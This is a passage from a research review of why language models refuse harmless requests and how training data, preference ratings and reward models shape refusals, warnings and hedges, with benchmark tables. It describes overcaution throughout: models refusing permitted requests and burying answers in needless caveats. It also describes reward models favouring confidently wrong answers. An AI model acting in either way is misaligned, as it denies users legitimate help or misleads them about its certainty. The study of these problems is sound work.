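Kim and Kim examined whether the training answers cause refusals of harmless requests. They trained four base models, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety answers came from a public collection in which 1,922 of 2,163 answers open with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that", and then give a reason. They used a language model to rewrite the 256 answers in several versions and kept the requests the same.

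The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that two of the models answered. The figures for harmful requests cover two collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Safety answers in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
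| Refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |

Deleting the refusal sentence raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 39 to 71 per cent. The reasons that worked best named the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal". When the reasons mentioned only "this kind of behavior", Llama answered 66 per cent. A specific reason presumably helps the model learn what made the request harmful.

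The position of the refusal also mattered. Llama answered 58 per cent of the harmless requests when the refusal was in the middle of the answer, and 60 per cent when it was at the end. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that base and chat models differ most in the first few words.

The loss of safety was small. At worst, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 8 per cent, in Mistral trained on the most specific reasons. On four further tests, some of which use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), the reason-only Llama complied with 20 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 21 per cent for the version trained on refusals and reasons. Part of the apparent loss may come from the scoring. The reason-only Llama's compliance on MaliciousInstruct was 6 per cent when a Llama model judged the answers, but 2 per cent when GPT-5.1 judged them.

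The length of the answers doesn't explain the result. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, the answers were about as short as the bare refusals, and Llama still answered 74 per cent of the harmless requests. The same pattern appeared in models with about 70 billion parameters, and in base models that were given the safety examples in a URIAL prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them.

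Models may learn some over-refusal by imitating their training examples. In one example, the user asks what happens if you leave a fork in a microwave for five minutes. The assistant declines to give instructions for doing so, then explains that the metal can spark, damage the oven and start a fire, which answers the question. The response would be good without the refusal. Kim and Kim didn't report how many of the 256 examples were like this.

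### Fewer refusals, but not fewer warnings

The reason-only model still warned people. Its answer about the house called the act illegal and dangerous, said that people could die, and advised anyone having trouble with their home to seek licensed professional help. The answer contained no stock refusal, but it withheld the instructions and was almost entirely caveats. That is unsurprising, since the model had trained on 256 answers that were also almost entirely caveats.

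A developer who wants fewer refusals could therefore delete the refusal sentences, but one who wants fewer warnings would have to change the reasons too. Kim and Kim's judge rejected answers that dwelt on risks without doing what the user asked, so their compliance rates do reflect the most extreme warnings. By a looser standard, the reason-only Llama answered 81 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 71. But even under the stricter standard, an answer that gave the balloon instructions and added a needless safety tip could count as compliance, and Kim and Kim don't report how common such tips were.

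### The trouble with a fixed opening

Opening words other than "I'm sorry" can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the share of harmless requests that Llama answered fell from 71 to 44 per cent. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, this version thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the reason-only version explained how to use epoxy putty.

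The phrase appeared only before warnings in the training data, so the model apparently learned to follow it with a warning. A fixed opening is also easy to learn and overuse. After training on refusals with reasons, Llama was almost certain of the first word of its response to harmful requests, with an entropy of 0.04 (0 is complete certainty). For harmless XSTest requests, the entropy was 0.25. In the model trained on reasons alone, it was 1.11 for harmful requests and 0.84 for harmless ones.

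Repetition seems to be only part of the problem, since varying the refusals helped some models but not others. Kim and Kim replaced the original sentences with 15 refusals they wrote themselves, some formal and some sympathetic. The share of harmless requests answered rose from 39 to 55 per cent in Llama and from 49 to 63 per cent in Mistral, but stayed at 44 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests also rose, to about 10 per cent. Varying the wording is therefore less effective than deleting the sentence, and not clearly safer.

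In another experiment, Kim and Kim tested whether models learn to refuse in response to particular words. They chose one word, added the refusal sentence only to the answers to requests containing it (about 51 of the 256), and then asked 50 harmless questions containing that word.

| Word | Llama: reason only | Llama: refusals added for this word | Mistral: reason only | Mistral: refusals added for this word |
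|---|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 82% | 62% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 86% | 70% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 52% | 34% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 68% | 40% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 92% | 76% |

Compliance fell for every word in both models, although for "kill" in Llama the drop was only three questions. Refusals therefore seem to attach to words, but they also spread more widely. Llama's compliance rate for "money" fell from 60 to 42 per cent even when the refusals were attached to any of the other four words.

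### How refusals spread to harmless requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the harmless wording in harmful requests. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video may include the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". If a model is trained to refuse that request, it can learn to associate refusing with those phrases as well as with the deception. Xue and colleagues call such phrases refusal triggers.

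To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from their training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o also rewrote the harmless versions to be progressively less like the originals, until this one asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refused very little at the start, by minimising

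loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to ordinary requests).

With α = 1, the model trained only on refusals and refused all the harmless versions. This is weak evidence about triggers, because such a model may refuse almost anything. The result for α = 0.2 is more informative. The model refused 71 per cent of the harmless versions and 45 per cent of the loosest rewrites, up from 4 and 2 per cent before training. So refusals became less common as requests became less like the training examples. But the loose rewrites also sound less like burglary, and the experiment can't separate the effect of resembling the training data from that of resembling crime in general.

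Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the same spread through the way training changes weights. All requests share one set of weights, so an adjustment that makes a model refuse one request also changes its response to others. For a small training step, the effect is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here x is the training request, such as the one about the house, and x′ is another request, such as the one about the balloon. The left-hand side is the change in the log probability that the model begins its response to x′ with the token y. G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's token scores for x, and the minus sign means that training moves the scores in the direction that reduces the loss. K measures how much a weight change that alters the scores for x also alters those for x′. A converts changes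 in scores into changes in log probability, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Lu and colleagues consider only the first token because it largely determines whether the model refuses.

In their simplified version, the change in the probability of refusing x′ is proportional to K(x′, x). Suppose a step makes the model 10 percentage points more likely to refuse the house request. If the balloon request has a relative similarity of 0.6 and a question about hurricanes 0.1, refusals of those would rise by about 6 points and 1 point. (These figures are invented.)

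Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that sounded harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The harmful and harmful-sounding requests were highly similar throughout fine-tuning, and they conclude that the model acquires this similarity in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse, and pretraining helps determine which harmless requests it also refuses. For part of the training, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10 per cent.

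They also found that harmful-sounding requests were more similar to ordinary requests than ordinary requests were to one another. By the same formula, the effect of training on ordinary answers should also spread to harmful-sounding requests and partly cancel the refusals. The outcome must then depend on the balance between the effects of training on refusals and on ordinary answers, which similarity to harmful requests alone can't predict.

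The two accounts are compatible, since shared wording is one reason why a model might represent two requests as similar. Xue and colleagues found that the everyday requests their model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered, which both accounts would predict. Both accounts focus on the requests, but Kim and Kim changed the result greatly by altering only the answers. This may be because G in the formula depends on the training answer. If all 256 answers begin with "I'm sorry", every training step raises the probability of that opening, and the effects add up. If they begin with "Counterfeiting" or "Engaging", the steps favour different first words. None of the three studies tested this combined explanation.

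### Changing the training data

The idea of using fewer refusals dates back to at least 2023. According to Lu and colleagues, Bianchi and colleagues found that year that a model responded safely to about 95 per cent of harmful requests when about 5 per cent of its fine-tuning examples were refusals. Lu and colleagues repeated the approach with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B then responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but Llama refused 21 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest and Qwen refused 34 per cent.

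Kim and Kim varied the number of safety examples. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal, then reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

Adding more bare refusals did more damage and barely improved safety, because with 256 of them the model already complied with at most 3 per cent of harmful requests. Extra reasons did no harm in Llama, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the reason-only rate fell from 65 to 54 per cent.

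Developers can also filter all refusals out of the data, but keeping the useful refusals requires a more selective method. Xue and colleagues paired 248 of their harmless rewrites with helpful answers and used them in place of about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Measure | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
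|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples clearly did better, but they were compared with a weak baseline, a model that refuses 96 per cent of maths problems. Lu and colleagues used a similar number of Alpaca examples and got far less over-refusal. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but in this experiment every refusal rate stayed well above that level except the one for maths, which was near zero. With reinforcement learning instead of SFT, refusals of everyday requests fell to 4 per cent, but the model answered 25 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 8 per cent when it trained with the Alpaca examples.

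Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity itself by adding a step before safety training, called contrastive refinement. It trains the model to separate its internal representations of harmful requests from those of harmless ones that sound harmful. This step used XSTest's 250 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones, so although XSTest scores improved, XSTest is not a fair test of the method. The table therefore gives results for OKTest and OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 automatically written requests. GPT-4o mini judged quality by choosing between each model's answers and those of the ordinary safety-tuned model, so 50 per cent means equal quality.

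| Model and method | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Preferred for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary safety tuning | 34% | 87% | 95% | 50% |
| The same plus answers to XSTest requests | 53% | 85% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Contrastive refinement first | 71% | 94% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety tuning | 59% | 89% | 93% | 50% |
| The same plus answers to XSTest requests | 59% | 87% | 91% | 49.7% |
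| Contrastive refinement first | 85% | 92% | 91% | 46.0% |

Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal considerably with little loss of safety. It also provides the best evidence for the similarity account, because the measured similarity between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful fell as well. However, GPT-4o mini judged the answers slightly worse, and Llama lost some knowledge, with its score on one set of science questions falling from 56 to 51 per cent.

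A developer can also change what training rewards. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completions. During reinforcement learning, the reward penalises answers that violate OpenAI's safety policy and otherwise depends on how helpful the answer is. A refusal can still score well if it is informative and suggests alternatives. Preference optimisation may also discourage refusals where raters dislike them.

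### Over-refusal in recent models

Balloon-style questions rarely cause refusals now. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on thousands of requests from public tests, and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused in its own words. FalseReject is a newer set of requests designed to provoke over-refusal.

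| Model | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 0.3 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on it or on similar questions, as Lu and colleagues did. The higher rates on the newer tests suggest that over-refusal has moved to harder cases, though some of those requests may be less clearly harmless than a question about balloons.

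Jordan also found that phrase matching can overstate or understate refusal rates. Across all the requests, including harmful ones, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 per cent, while the judges found 20.9 per cent. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0 per cent and the judges found 11.5 per cent. Xue and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both counted phrases, so their exact over-refusal rates are uncertain.

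Many of the refusals that users see come from outside the model. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before or during the answer. It blocked 17.4 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard requests sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Over all the tests, the classifier accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals. The other five models had few such blocks or none.

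Some models now refuse harmless requests mainly in biology and computer security. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of attempts at harmless biology requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 per cent, although these figures come from only 12 requests, each tried five times. Refusal rates can also depend heavily on how a request is framed. On the full set, which also includes requests that aren't harmless, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent of requests in their original form and 86.7 per cent under another framing.

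Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refuses harmless requests about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found the same model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On security-related coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but expects them to still block some as a precaution. Rewriting the model's safety training examples would not remove those blocks, because they come from the classifiers.

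## What raters and reward models prefer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers, so a developer can read the examples to see which refusals and warnings it is likely to learn. Preference optimisation is harder to inspect because the model can pick up anything that tends to differ between the preferred and rejected answers, including things the raters never thought about. For example, if raters slightly favour answers about ibuprofen that leave out "probably", the model may stop using the word.

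### From scores to preferences

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for turning scores into preferences, called the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two scores:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose "Most healthy adults can take the two together" scores 1.2 and the same sentence with "probably" scores 1.0. (The numbers are invented.) The difference is 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the sentence without the hedge 1/(1 + 0.82) of the time, or about 55 per cent. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula predicts the raters' actual choices as well as possible.

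Even a preference of 55 to 45 can change a chat model a lot. In RLHF, the model trains to raise its score, while a penalty keeps it close to the version it started from. In the standard form of this objective, the ideal result multiplies the odds of giving answer A instead of B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common choice, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to write "probably" half the time would then write it about 12 per cent of the time. DPO aims at the same result. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but the calculation shows why a bias too small to notice in the ratings can be obvious in the model.

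### Human raters and hedges

The best-known evidence that preference training discourages hedges comes from 2023 models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and, in most prompts, asked them how certain they were. The researchers then counted hedges, which they call weakeners, and strengtheners such as "I'm 100% certain".

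The base and instruction-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 used more hedges than strengtheners (expressions of confidence), while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat model had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the effects of the two stages. Across the nine models in the main experiment, 47 per cent of the answers with a strengthener were wrong.

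To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, to score replies to questions about capital cities. In a separate experiment, they showed 25 people the beginnings of such replies and asked them whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

| Wording of the reply | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
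| Plain ("It's…") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthened ("I'm certain it's…") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") | −1.86 | 10% |

If a hedged reply and a plain one had these average scores, the hedged one would win about 3 times in 1,000 under the formula. But the reward model scored plain and strengthened replies very differently, even though people trusted them about equally, so it wasn't simply scoring how sure a reply sounds.

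Finally, Zhou and colleagues examined the preference data used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of the preferred texts and 5.02 per cent of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also rarer in the preferred texts, at 2.72 per cent against 2.95. They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

The preference data supports that conclusion less firmly than the reward scores do. In relative terms, hedges were 11 per cent rarer in the preferred texts and strengtheners 8 per cent rarer, so the annotators seem to have disliked both almost equally. A direct comparison is better evidence, since hedged texts won 8 per cent less often than strengthened ones. But people and models tend to hedge when they know less, so the annotators may have rejected weak answers that happened to contain hedges, and the reward model could have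 learned to penalise the hedge itself.

### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the one that led a standard ranking. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. A sensible reward model would score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

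None of the five reward models followed this order. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, a direct wrong answer usually scored higher than a hedged wrong one. The exception was the Allen Institute's model on a set called PlausibleQA. Hedging the right answer also made the reward models pick it over a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows this drop for each model. The other two columns show how often a hedged right answer beat a direct wrong one on MMLU, a large test of general and academic knowledge, before and after a correction the researchers devised.

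| Reward model | Fall in accuracy, four question sets | Hedged right answer wins, MMLU | The same after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 points | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 points | 30.9% | 78.2% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 23.1 points | 55.6% | 79.9% |
| Allen Institute Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 points | 56.8% | 81.3% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 points | 46.3% | 73.0% |

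Three of the five reward models would give a chat model a higher score on average for being confidently wrong than for being right and unsure. OpenAssistant is close to guessing on many of these questions and has little accuracy to lose, so its small fall isn't a sign of better judgement. The newer models penalise hedges more consistently. On the MMLU questions they got wrong, they still scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 82 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for OpenAssistant.

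The correction needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's internal state for many hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, p, of length 1. They then removed that direction from the internal state h of every new answer before the model computed its score:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This correction left average accuracy on a broad test of reward models at 70.1 per cent. It also made the scores more sensible. On MMLU, the corrected models still preferred direct wording in 58 to 75 per cent of cases when they had the question right, but in only 34 to 50 per cent when they had it wrong. The bias against hedges is therefore simple enough to remove, at least for one stock phrase. Fein and colleagues did not train chat models with the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much more those models would hedge.

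### An AI judge that favours hedges

Many developers now have a language model choose the better answer, which can increase hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models that answer questions about images, using VLFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images, rated answers from a pool of 12 models. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794). For "appears to be" and its variants, the ratio was 1.85.

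They then used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model, on preferences from an AI judge. The table shows its hedging on three tests of whether a model describes things that aren't in the picture.

| Test | Hedges before DPO | Hedges after DPO | Answers with a hedge, before | Answers with a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
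| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

Overall, the model hedged 2.3 times as much as before. This figure compares total hedges, not hedges per word, so longer answers could account for some of the rise. The preference for hedges came from the judge, not from the answers available to it. When Liang and colleagues used features inside the vision-language model to label pairs by how well each answer matched the image, preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedges (a ratio of 1.02).

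They also tried to test current judges directly, by rewording 96 answers without adding or removing any objects. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all gave the reworded answers slightly higher scores. But the rewording added an opening phrase and a sentence of filler as well as hedges, so the experiment can't show that the hedges in particular raised the scores.

### Why the effect can go either way

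The preference formula itself doesn't favour or penalise hedges, so their effect on a rating depends on what raters are looking for and how else the answers differ. When the question is about a capital city, a hedge makes a right answer less useful, and it often comes from someone who doesn't know the answer. A judge checking an image description for invented objects has reason to be lenient about hedges, because if the picture has no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller mistake than "there is a dog". GPT-4V may have applied that leniency too widely.

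One round of training can also make some hedges more common and others rarer. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3's chat models used expressions like "almost" less often than people do, but used "seem" and "appear" more often. A rater could easily find "almost" sloppy and "seem" careful.

### Caution and refusals in seven preference datasets

The studies of hedging started with a list of words to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead searched seven preference datasets for whatever distinguished the two answers in a pair. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model then read example pairs and put each feature into words, such as "refuses user's request".

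To see which features went with winning, they fitted

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), z is how much more of the feature answer A has, ℓ is the difference in length, and α is a constant. (This β is the weight of the feature and has nothing to do with the penalty in RLHF.) It is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward broken into parts. The table shows how much the features most relevant to caution changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, at a given length.

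| Preference data | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Cautious and non-committal, for example with disclaimers | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
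| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tülu 3 | Talks about being an AI and its abilities or limits | −20 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

Users of Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers, disliked both refusals and disclaimers. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, also marked down uncertainty, but they preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets is therefore training on contradictory preferences about refusals. In Community Alignment, the seventh dataset, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances changed its chance of being preferred by only one percentage point.

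These results are correlations. In HH-RLHF, uncertainty and deflection form a single feature, so the 14-point penalty may apply mostly to answers that avoid the question. A well-placed hedge would be most useful on questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, but Movva and colleagues removed those questions.

Šekrst found the phrase "As an AI language model" very often in OLMo 2's preference data but couldn't say whether it belonged to the preferred or the rejected answers. In Tülu 3, an earlier project from the same institute as OLMo 2, answers that talked about being an AI tended to lose. In PRISM, too, answers that didn't mention being an AI won about 8 points more often. If OLMo 2's data is similar, the phrase is common there partly because it appears in losing answers. Yet preference optimisation did not make OLMo 2 1B describe itself as an AI any less. This may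 be because Šekrst's prompts asked about feelings and consciousness, where being an AI is relevant, whereas raters may mainly dislike the mention in answers about other topics.

### Relabelling the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were justified. In these pairs, one model declined to write something toxic or sexual, the other wrote it, and the voter nearly always chose the answer that complied. A separate feature, avoiding sexual descriptions, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, and this effect hardly changed when they excluded pairs containing an explicit refusal.

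They trained one reward model on the original votes and others on versions with the winner and loser swapped in up to 1,000 of these pairs. On a test where a reward model must pick the safe answer out of four, guessing would score 25 per cent. The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9 per cent, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 pairs swapped, the score rose to 46.2 per cent, and results for maths, following instructions and other skills stayed about the same.

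A small share of the data can determine how a reward model scores refusals, so relabelling that share is an easy way to control them. But at 46.2 per cent accuracy, the reward model still makes the wrong choice more than half the time. A chat model trained this way might also start refusing harmless requests, as models do after SFT on too many refusals.

The votes matter beyond training because Arena also uses them to rank models. After the same relabelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. A developer who wanted a high place in the original ranking had a reason to make its models refuse less.

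### What people say they want

People who vote against cautious answers may still say they value safety. Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), using the PRISM dataset, for which 1,396 people in 35 countries first said how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. They then talked to models from late 2023 and rated the answers from 1 to 100. On average, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100, well above creativity (69.8) but below helpfulness (89.6) and factual accuracy (88.7).

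The researchers counted caution phrases, such as "consult your", "it is important to note" and "not a substitute", and compared the ratings of different answers to the same prompt. They controlled for the model, the order of the answers and eleven other features of the text. The table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating | Standard error |
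|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 0.19 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | 0.16 |
| Refusal or AI-disclaimer language | −2.14 | 0.20 |

Caution phrases made essentially no difference. Given the standard error, the true figure is between about −0.3 and +0.4, far from the penalty for refusals and AI disclaimers. People who considered safety especially important didn't reward the phrases detectably more than others did, and people didn't find the answers they had chosen any safer when those answers contained more of the phrases.

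Chen and colleagues also measured how safe other participants found each model's answers. People who gave safety a high priority gave higher ratings to the models that others perceived as safe. They seem to want safe answers, as they say they do, but not to judge safety by the number of warnings.

The phrase lists are crude, which matters most for the result near zero. The caution list includes "risk", "safety" and "ethical", so an answer explaining road safety counts as cautious even if it contains no warning. Raters could also like useful warnings and dislike needless ones, but the list counts both the same. The other list combines "As an AI" with "I'm sorry, but" and "I cannot provide", so it can't separate the penalty for disclaimers from that for refusals. Movva and colleagues' findings on PRISM suggest that raters disliked both, but they come from a second analysis of the same ratings,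 so they aren't independent evidence.

Disclaimers also make answers longer, and longer answers got much higher ratings. The figure for caution phrases excludes this effect because the analysis holds length constant. But unless developers favour concise answers, as Olmo 3's did, training on preference data could reward a model for the extra words in "It is important to consult your doctor" even if raters don't care about the advice.

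### Hedges that reflect real uncertainty

Where a model hedges matters more than how much it hedges. In the answer about ibuprofen, "probably" is useful if the model includes it only when it is less sure. If the model puts "probably" in every medical answer, the reader learns nothing from the word.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They allowed for models using words differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was nearly certain, a reader who knew this could still learn from the word.

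To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they asked it the same question K more times and had another model count how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / K).

If 2 out of 10 new answers contradict "The capital is probably Dodoma", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.8. For each hedge a model used often enough, such as "probably", Liu and Cohan calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it. They did the same for sentences with no hedge.

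The table shows five of the models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of these averages within a set of questions, divided by their mean. The other columns show how closely the ranking of hedges, from least to most confident, matched from one set of questions to another. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Spread | Match between rankings | Match without unhedged sentences |
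|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The spread is small, so a model's different hedges stand for similar levels of confidence. It was even smaller in some newer models, at 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of these five models, much of the apparent stability in the rankings disappears when the unhedged sentences are left out. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore some evidence of its confidence, and much better evidence than its choice between "likely" and "possibly". The meaning of a hedge also shifted with the subject. Confidence estimates based on one set of questions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions of the same kind, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different set.

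When an answer's wording matched the model's confidence poorly, it tended to contain the expressions that models used when they were most confident. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use these expressions automatically, whereas those that go with low confidence reflect more genuine doubt. Telling a model that it had good insight into its own uncertainty didn't help, and it narrowed the spread in the four models they tested.

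The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary chats because the prompt told the models to hedge when unsure. Repeated answers can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Every model in the study had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether preference training weakened the link between hedges and confidence or the link was never strong.

Training could strengthen the link only if it rewarded doubt in the right places. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and checking which label each reward model scored highest. In a well-calibrated reward model, "high" would win mainly on questions the model could answer itself. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's ability to answer was only 0.35 in the best model and about zero in OpenAssistant's. Removing the directions associated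 with the confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama model, the correction evidently removed some real information about confidence along with the bias, and applying it at half strength avoided the loss.

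## Removing the responsible examples and retraining: OLMo 3

Movva and colleagues changed how a reward model scored refusals by swapping the winner and loser in 1,000 pairs. A refusal is easy to spot, so they knew which pairs to swap. The examples behind a habit like presenting both sides of every issue are harder to find, because the habit could come from any of thousands of conversations. Rosser and Lee tried to find such examples for Olmo 3. They scored about 25,000 SFT examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, deleted the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. Refusal was the clear exception among the seven habits they studied; for most of the others, this worked no better than deleting examples at random.

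The retraining was a small-scale approximation of Olmo 3's actual training. It started from the mid-trained Olmo 3 7B and kept the model's weights fixed, training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer. The examples were a 1 per cent sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The seven behaviours were bold formatting, both-sides framing, references to ethical frameworks, liberal-leaning answers, answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing a request while steering the user elsewhere. Each had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. None of the seven is a disclaimer. Both-sides framing is the closest to a hedge, since it lets a model avoid taking a side.

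### Four ways to score a training example

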